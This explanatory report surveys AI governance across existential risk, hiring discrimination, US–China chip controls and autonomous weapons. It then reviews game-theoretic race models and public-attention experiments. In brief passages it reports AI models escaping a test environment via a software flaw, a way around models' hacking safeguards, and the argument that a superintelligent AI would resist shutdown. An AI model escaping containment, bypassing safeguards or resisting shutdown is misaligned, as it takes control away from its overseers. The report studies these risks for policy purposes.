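# Governing AI as an existential, societal, competitive and military problem at once

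## Four policy problems and the idea of a single framework

AI governance consists of the laws, regulators, standards and international agreements that governments use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it is recent. Companies, governments and professional bodies began publishing ethics guidelines in large numbers after 2016. The European Union adopted a general statute, the AI Act, in 2024. That year, American state legislators introduced nearly 700 bills on AI, up from 191 the year before. Governments have also met at AI summits since 2023, but they have not agreed on how much to regulate or by what means. At the Paris summit of 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's agreement.

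Part of the disagreement is about what the problem is. Legislators hear that AI could escape human control, that it already damages people's lives, that a rival country might take the lead, and that armed forces will let machines choose whom to kill. Each of these worries has its own experts, committees and body of law. But frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, matter to all four, and they are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A rule written for one problem therefore often applies to the same companies, and sometimes the same model, as the rules for the others.

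### The four problems

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. There are no past cases to learn from, so the discussion relies on scenarios. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes severe scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is. The nearest real event came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Nobody permanently lost control, so the case illustrates only one step of these scenarios.

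Societal harm is damage to people or institutions from AI in civilian use, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss or harm to children. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday, saying its screening tool had repeatedly rejected him for jobs. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* puts the number of rejections at between 80 and 100. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead on June 22, 2026. One claim is that the software relies on stand-ins for protected traits, such as gaps in employment history, which illness can cause. Workday denies the claims and says its customers make the hiring decisions. No court has yet ruled on whether the tool discriminates. Lawyers are watching the case because Mobley sued the maker of the software instead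 of the employers who used it.

International competition is rivalry between states, chiefly the United States and China, for the lead in AI. It becomes a race when each side speeds up because of the other. It is a security dilemma when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. The analyst Paul Scharre, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), thinks this term fits AI much better than "arms race" does. As part of the rivalry, American export controls barred Chinese companies from buying the best American AI chips, so some rented time on them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters will need a licence for hardware bound for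 any data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need one, whatever their use.

Military use is the use of AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies, from analysis and planning to weapons. Autonomous weapons draw the most argument. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose operator makes every targeting decision is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, say that drones able to strike on their own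 have already flown in a few conflicts. Outsiders can seldom check this because armies rarely publish how much a human was involved in a given attack.

| Problem | Who suffers | Whom the law would have to bind | Usual legal tool | Who normally decides | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Everyone, including future generations | The few developers of frontier models, private or state-run | Licensing, audits, tests before release | No settled body; so far legislatures and the developers themselves | Humans keep the ability to correct or stop AI systems, indefinitely |
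| Societal harm | Job applicants, workers, children, victims of fraud | Makers of AI products and the organisations that use them | Product rules and liability | Legislatures, consumer and labour regulators, courts | Less harm, and redress for those who suffer it |
| International competition | States that fall behind; everyone, if rivalry ends in war | Exporters of chips and models, data-centre operators, and governments | Export controls (government permission to sell or share a technology abroad) | Trade and security ministries, heads of government | Disputed: a secure lead, or a rivalry that stays peaceful |
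| Military use | Civilians in war zones, soldiers | Armed forces and their suppliers | The law of war and procurement contracts | Defence ministries; states in negotiation | Lawful attacks for which a human answers |

Unlike discrimination, competition between states has no clear defendant. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes geopolitical risk as a second-order effect, meaning that the damage comes more from the instability a race produces than from anything an AI system does. The remedies therefore lie in managing relations between states, but there is no agreement on which steps improve those relations. American officials treat export controls as protection, while *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a proposal for worldwide cooperation, lists them among the causes of the problem on the ground that they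 break up the networks through which countries innovate and respond to risks together.

### Four debates with separate origins

The two debates about states, over autonomous weapons and chip controls, began in different institutions. Diplomats took up autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols already covered mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They worked from the law of war, and any member could veto a decision. The talks continue. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) describes a new two-year mandate, agreed in November 2026, to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding, although 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. Chip controls came out of the US Commerce Department in the early 2020s, from officials and trade lawyers concerned with what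 China could buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, much of their later history has been an effort to find and close loopholes, with an October 2023 rule on chips sent to third countries for Chinese firms and the 2026 rule on rented computing power.

The debates over AI ethics and extinction, by contrast, developed mostly among researchers. By 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which converged on principles such as transparency, justice and privacy. The extinction debate began before 2023, but it reached legislators through a one-sentence statement published on May 30 of that year, whose signatories called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the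 AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The two groups of researchers have mostly worked apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traced co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If the groups were the same size and researchers paired at random, about half would. The study covers researchers in machine learning and language processing, not ministries. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) did find work connecting the two fields, most of which treats alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as a question of values and power that must account for social harms.

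### One model, four rules

Suppose a company trains one frontier model and sells all its customers access to the same version over the internet. An employer uses it to screen job applicants, and a bank uses it to search its own software for flaws. An army buys it for planning and later for choosing targets, and a rival state wants it for its intelligence service.

The EU AI Act regulates an employer's AI system according to its purpose. It lists systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and the European Commission gives the example of a tool that runs background checks and gives the recruiter a risk score. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a system that materially influences a decision about someone's career is likely high-risk, while one that does purely logistical work is likely not. So a model falls under the rule when it ranks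 candidates, but probably not when it books their interviews. In the United States, a court would more likely take up the question after candidates had been rejected, as in Mobley's case.

Regulating by purpose works poorly for the bank's use, because the answer that lets a defender repair a flaw also lets a thief exploit it, and their requests may look identical. A regulator would have to test what the model can do before release, then decide who gets access and with what safeguards. This is the licensing approach. The example also raises existential risk, since the models that escaped in July 2026 got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and a hiring rule would not address any of these concerns.

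Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* examines, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells one model to both employers and an army must therefore still follow the Act's hiring rules. The Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion partly by pointing to public international law, which still applies and requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on whoever fights. The seller can influence how its system is used through the contract, but that influence can be slight. After Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the government put the company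 on a national security blacklist, as The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

Concern about rival states leads to export controls. On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use them, and officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking skills. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Access returned in stages, first for "trusted partners" on June 26. In the meantime a customer with staff in Canada had gone to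 court, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq.

An order like that, applied to the imaginary model, would shut off the employer's screening tool along with the rival's access. The rules also conflict in less dramatic ways. European law gives regulators reason to want outsiders to test a hiring system for bias, but under the June order a European auditor would have been a foreign person and would have needed a licence from Washington to run the tests.

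### What a single framework could mean

People who want a single framework for AI may have in mind one law, one regulator or one treaty. One law would set the rules for all four problems within a jurisdiction. One regulator would have authority over all four, whether it enforced one statute or several. One treaty would be an agreement among states on all four, which each state would carry out at home.

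A single agency, a single statute and a single treaty can each exist without the others. One agency could apply discrimination law to the employer and a licensing law to the developer. One statute could leave the employer to labour inspectors and the army to a defence ministry. A treaty would not reach the imaginary company until some government passed a law to implement it. The EU's statute, the best-known attempt at one law, leaves out the army. The usual model for a treaty or a world agency is nuclear governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this line of work, which often returns to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency promotes civilian nuclear power and also inspects states so that they do not divert material to bombs, and this double task makes it an attractive model for governing a dual-use technology. The comparison is weaker on the physical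 side, because inspectors can count fuel rods, while a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

Any such framework faces four tests, the first of which is whether it covers all four problems. The EU Act does not cover military use, and whether it does much about existential risk was already in dispute in 2023. That year, in CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, Michael Frank argued that the draft's main weakness was its comprehensiveness. He wrote that sorting applications by risk across every sector would do little to prevent catastrophes and would sacrifice some of AI's benefits.

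One test of a framework is whether its rules are consistent with each other. For example, one rule might require an auditor to inspect a model while another forbids the auditor access to it. Four separate laws can produce such a conflict by accident, but a single statute with four chapters could too.

It is unclear whether anyone could enforce a control on the imaginary model. Both recent American controls rest on uncertain legal authority. The Commerce Department had long advised that remote access to software or computing power was not an export, and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would change this. Controls also have a practical limit, because Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* cites a US government evaluation of July 2026 that found one of these comparable to an American model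 about six months older, so a control on the imaginary model might give its home country a lead of only months.

A single framework might not pass. Frank thought Congress should start with existential risk because it drew support from both parties, and that this support would erode if legislators began with issues they agreed on less. If that is right, a broader bill would be harder to pass, since every problem added to it brings its own opponents. In Geneva, the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single opponent can block an agreement.

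## Theories of why competition weakens safety rules

A developer that holds back a new model for testing gives its rivals time to catch up. Theories of AI races start from this trade-off and concern how far competition weakens precautions and what could strengthen them again. Some are mathematical models, which are used to find an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Others are prose arguments about war, lobbying and the balance of power.

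### Capability, safety and enmity

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

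A team gets 1 point if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.1 and sets its safety level at 0.5. To overtake it, the other team must set its level just below 0.4. At enmity 1 it will do so, because a rival's victory is worth nothing to it and a nearly 40% chance of success is better than that. The leader has to respond with a lower level, the laggard undercuts it again, and this goes on until the leader reaches 0.1. The laggard could then win only by taking no precautions at all, which would make disaster certain, so it gives up and the leader wins with a 90% chance of disaster.

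At enmity 0.2, the laggard gains nothing by undercutting the leader, so the leader can stay at a safety level of 0.5. If the leader wins at that level, the laggard expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points, and overtaking at a safety level of 0.4 would bring it at most 0.4 points. In general, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

When every team knows every team's capability, adding teams raises the chance of disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give a two-thirds chance of disaster with two teams and five-sixths with five. Giving teams more information also raises the chance of disaster. Suppose capability matters more, ranging from 0 to 2, and two teams again have enmity 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own, the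 chance of disaster is one in three. If both know everything, it is about 42%. A team that knows no one's capability gains too little from cutting safety to justify the extra risk, whereas a leader that sees a rival close behind must cut safety or lose the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought the case with no information fairly described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. It fits less well now that anyone can compare the leading models on public benchmarks.

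### Two firms that can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, but companies can repeatedly slow down or speed up in response to what competitors do. After the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

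In the model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold, which represents safety knowledge and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a steady rate that is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above it.

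Firms that follow the pacing strategy race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If the firms are level and slightly above the threshold, both pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races while the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait. The strategy does not guarantee restraint from every starting point. When safety has fallen far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it never stops racing. Slowing down is therefore easier to arrange early.

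Whether the firms would follow this strategy depends on how dangerous racing is compared with the profit from moving faster. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger in one number, the effective hazard. The thresholds for it depend on the speed of safety progress (g), the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit (α), and the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it (β). If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms is not. Between the two thresholds, either pacing or racing can happen.

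In one of their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would earn more if both paced. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so it races. The firms already have an incentive to slow down together, but neither has a reason to expect the other to keep to the slower pace.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more from racing than from pacing, so they have no reason to promise each other restraint. The model counts a disaster only as lost profit, but Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they took some of society's losses into account.

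Companies also use models internally before releasing them. When Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between development and release, a firm can race unseen for that long and has a lasting lead by the time its rival notices. Pacing is impossible with or without a delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it survives any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who follow a company's internal work would shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

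In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams become more reckless when they can see each other, because each learns only how close the race is and then makes a single choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, firms that can see each other become more careful, because each learns whether its rival kept to the slower pace and can start racing if it did not. A law that forces companies to disclose the capability of their internal models would probably help if the companies are also supposed to keep to some pace. Otherwise, it might only show them how close the race is.

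### Does a worse disaster slow the race?

One might expect that if a disaster were bad enough, nobody would risk it. Two papers from 2026 disagree about this.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at two states close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work humans do. The state that deploys first pays a cost and, if the system is safe, takes nearly the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same disaster.

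Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and each state would lose 100 in a disaster. With a prize of 60, a state that deploys expects 30 from the prize, minus 10 for deployment and 50 for the risk of disaster, which is a net loss of 30. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects to lose 50, so it deploys. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so a state deploys whenever the prize is worth more than 20, although it expects a net gain only above 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If each state would lose 300 in a disaster, the lower threshold stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 320, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

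A state has a stronger incentive to deploy first if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's only 40%, deploying first cuts the chance of a disaster by 20 percentage points. If a disaster is a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 20, twice the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even a system with no economic value. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

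Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost all economically relevant mental tasks. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure loosely based on expert surveys. A state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be any multiple of this.

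Roussel and colleagues model two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology. Both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, both racing and both pausing are stable, and the result depends on trust. Above that range, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state has a large lead, it may pause out of caution while the laggard races because it sees racing as its only chance.

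The papers differ mainly in what they assume happens when a state holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway and that its system is just as likely to fail. Tan's model leaves out the possibility that neither deploys, which in the example above is worth 0 to each side, better than −30. Tan acknowledges this and argues that models of cooperation describe the time before a race begins, whereas in a race under way "the opponent's acceleration is the default". Roussel and colleagues assume that the rival is still deciding. In their model, holding back lowers the risk even if the rival races, because the cautious state may still win.

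Both assumptions are debatable. It is hard to know whether a race has passed the point where rivals would still respond to restraint, and Tan offers no test for this. Roussel and colleagues model a pause in which the states give up little, because if both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, safely. Under a ban that left both without it, they would give up more, so a catastrophe would have to be worse before they preferred the ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, among other evidence. President Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office in 2025, so governments have not all moved in one direction.

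Tan thinks policy can close the suicide region. One way is to make anyone who deploys without a safety certificate forfeit a large deposit. The deposit has to be due before any disaster, because there might be nobody left to collect it afterwards. Removing the region entirely would take a deposit of twice the cost of the disaster. Tan admits that no company or state could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. Another way is to promise the loser a share of the prize, which the formula puts at about 45% for the numbers above. Tan also expects inspections to calm the race early on, when the leader can see that its rival is far behind, but to cause a sprint at the end, when the laggard can see that it is about to lose.

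### What audits would achieve without a speed limit

In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord, accepting safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how the accord would affect a race between three labs. In the model, each lab divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first lab to finish is the most likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

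In the main scenario, the three labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the same research share for all three, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. The audits might still make labs devote more of their computing power to safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the model then allows, leaving less for customers. If the labs kept the 25% safety share and also followed a common speed rule, the chance would be about 4%.

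If only one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a rule binding every lab would achieve.

These figures describe a scenario, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the chance to about 4%, so there is much less to gain. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The calculation therefore shows what the accord would do if labs race this hard, but it is not evidence that they do. Even in the model, audits bring a large benefit, lowering the chance from 75% to 54%.

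According to Gan, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. Gan's calculation leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. Publication would slow a race between American companies by giving away the kind of knowledge that American export controls are meant to protect, which makes it harder to deal with all the races at once.

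| Model | Who races | Does a worse or likelier disaster slow the race? | Effect of seeing a rival's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | No answer: the cost of disaster is fixed | More risk than when teams know nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Yes, a likelier disaster favours pacing | Pacing becomes easier |
| Tan | Two states | No | Calm early on, then a sprint |
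| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Yes, if it is bad enough | Not in the model |
| Gan | Three labs | No clear answer: Gan fixes the racing speed in advance | Full publication of findings ends the race |

### The security dilemma and the dangers of a race between states

Political scientists described how states frighten each other into arming long before anyone applied the idea to AI. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis analysed it in 1978. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) summarises Jervis as arguing that the dilemma persists even when every state prefers peace, because no higher authority can make states keep their promises.

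Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the prospect of superintelligence could set off an intense dilemma of this kind between the United States and China. They warn that the United States might lose a race it helped to start, that the race might cause a war, or that the winner might build something no human can control.

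They argue that an AI race could make war more likely. Faster military AI leaves less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground might hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of nuclear retaliation, is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments may each believe they are ahead and go to war. A race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

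Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether a state would attack to stop its rival from building superintelligence first. They find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that unfounded fears of a first strike can also make leaders quick to act in a crisis.

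Losing control of AI is a danger that earlier arms races did not have. Unlike a missile, a superintelligent system might pursue aims of its own, and almost any aim would give it a reason to avoid being switched off. Rendall and colleagues describe a second security dilemma, between people and machines. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expected them to shut it down. Each side would then have a reason to act first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

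### Racing as an argument against regulation

In the models, competition weakens safety because racers cut their own precautions. It can also weaken safety through politics, when companies and officials use the race as a reason to have fewer rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea of winning first and dealing with the risks later. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could "undermine" national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

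Abiri rejects three assumptions behind the argument. The first is that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules greatly slow innovation. Abiri's evidence against this is largely research about environmental law, which mostly finds small effects on competitiveness and sometimes finds that rules encourage new technology. The third is that speed makes a country safer. Abiri argues that it makes a country less safe, because hackers, makers of biological weapons and rival states would all benefit from the missing safeguards.

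The evidence on the lasting lead is fairly strong, and it fits the American government evaluation of July 2026, which put one Chinese model about six months behind. The evidence on innovation is weaker, because an environmental standard is not much like a rule that holds back a finished model for months of testing. Such delays are the whole problem in the models by Gan and by Armstrong and colleagues. A rule that only requires companies to report accidents would slow them far less, so the effect probably differs from rule to rule.

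### The case that falling behind is worse

Many officials and company leaders think falling behind in AI is the greater danger. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. According to an American Enterprise Institute commentary cited by Roussel and colleagues, a one-sided American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries with different values, but by September 2026 he was calling for slower development.

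One argument is that the first country to build very powerful AI may gain a decisive military and economic advantage. A rival that gets there first may use this advantage to dominate others and may be less careful about safety. On this view, if the rival will not stop, a country that stops alone gives up influence over the outcome without removing the danger.

The models support part of this argument. In Gan's scenario, one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, and in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm that slows down alone loses money. But the models don't support dropping rules that bind all competitors equally, because such rules stop the race in Gan's model. A national law, however, binds only the companies within its reach.

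Much of the remaining disagreement is about how bad it would be to lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an enmity of 1 means that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. People who most fear second place have an enmity near 1. Some may think a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster, but Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1 only to exclude them. Roussel and colleagues allow for a catastrophe many times worse than defeat. Models can't settle this disagreement because they take these values as assumptions.

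Writers also disagree about whether a short lead matters. If Chinese companies are only months behind, an American lead seems too brief to be worth much risk. But if AI soon begins to improve itself rapidly, a few months could be decisive. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but note that other writers expect espionage to eliminate any such lead.

The case also depends on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In the United States, by contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. If Rendall and colleagues are right, an American sprint could start a race with China.

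Others point to signs of a race in China. The American Enterprise Institute's commentary cites Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes Beijing sacrificing regulation in a similar, though not identical, way. China's final rules on generative AI of July 2023 dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept content controls, security assessments and the duty to register algorithms.

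China competes hard in AI, and at least one of its companies says it is aiming for superintelligence, but neither fact shows that the state has a programme to reach it first. Outsiders cannot easily check whether such a programme exists because, as Abiri notes, the Party's internal deliberations are closed and scholars have to infer its intentions from speeches and rule changes.

### What the models leave out

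The only harm in the five models is a single catastrophe, and they count only the racers' own losses. None includes harms to people such as job applicants, fraud victims or children. Tan's "social planner", who is supposed to decide for society, adds up only the losses of the two competing states. Gan excludes both customers' gains from AI and outsiders' losses.

The models explain little about most rules against societal harm because they assume that safety always reduces speed. A law on hiring software mainly binds employers and the makers of such software, and probably has little effect on how fast anyone trains a frontier model. The models therefore don't explain why a race would weaken such a law.

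These models also leave out military use. Winning may bring military power, as in Tan's model, but no model includes an army choosing how to use AI or anyone deciding whether to trust a weapon. None places companies inside competing states either. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that wants its companies to slow down at home and stay ahead of foreign rivals faces a race between companies and a race between states at once.

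The largest gap in these theories is that they leave out legislatures. Gan and Tan assume that everyone obeys a measure imposed from outside, a common rule for Gan and a deposit for Tan, so nobody has to draft it, lobby against it or find a majority for it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as one rational actor. American parties, however, compete for the presidency every four years, which may favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest.

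A race can also lead a legislature to weaken rules that have little to do with the race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The measure did not become law.

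## Experiments on attention, racing and military decisions

Much of the debate over AI policy rests on claims about how people behave. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, politicians cite a race with China as a reason for fewer rules, and models of AI races predict when a competitor will cut back on safety. Researchers can test such claims by giving groups of people different messages or rules and comparing what they do. Most participants are online volunteers paid a few pounds or dollars, so applying the results to a legislature or a state requires further argument.

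### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on the real harm AI does instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call the claim behind such appeals the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American.

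One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in topic. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

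Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). The distraction hypothesis predicts that their ratings for present harms would fall. On the same scale, these rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 could be due to chance after correction for the number of tests. The second experiment gave some support to the hypothesis, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was close to statistical significance after correction. The third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate more statements, found no such drop.

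The experiments are good evidence about individual readers, although no outside team seems to have repeated them. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because participants could rate every risk as high as they liked, whereas a committee that spends a hearing on loss of control can't spend the same hours on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

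If the two topics do compete for the public's attention, extinction may attract less of it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst, and those about jobs and children performed best. Several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to learn which messages work.

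### What gets a legislator's attention

In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. According to the researchers' summary, reposted by The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

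The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. These percentages are relative to the control group, so the number of extra offices may be small. If 5 in every 100 control offices had responded, for example, a 34% increase would mean fewer than 7 in 100. Offices responded equally to messages about competition and messages about ethics.

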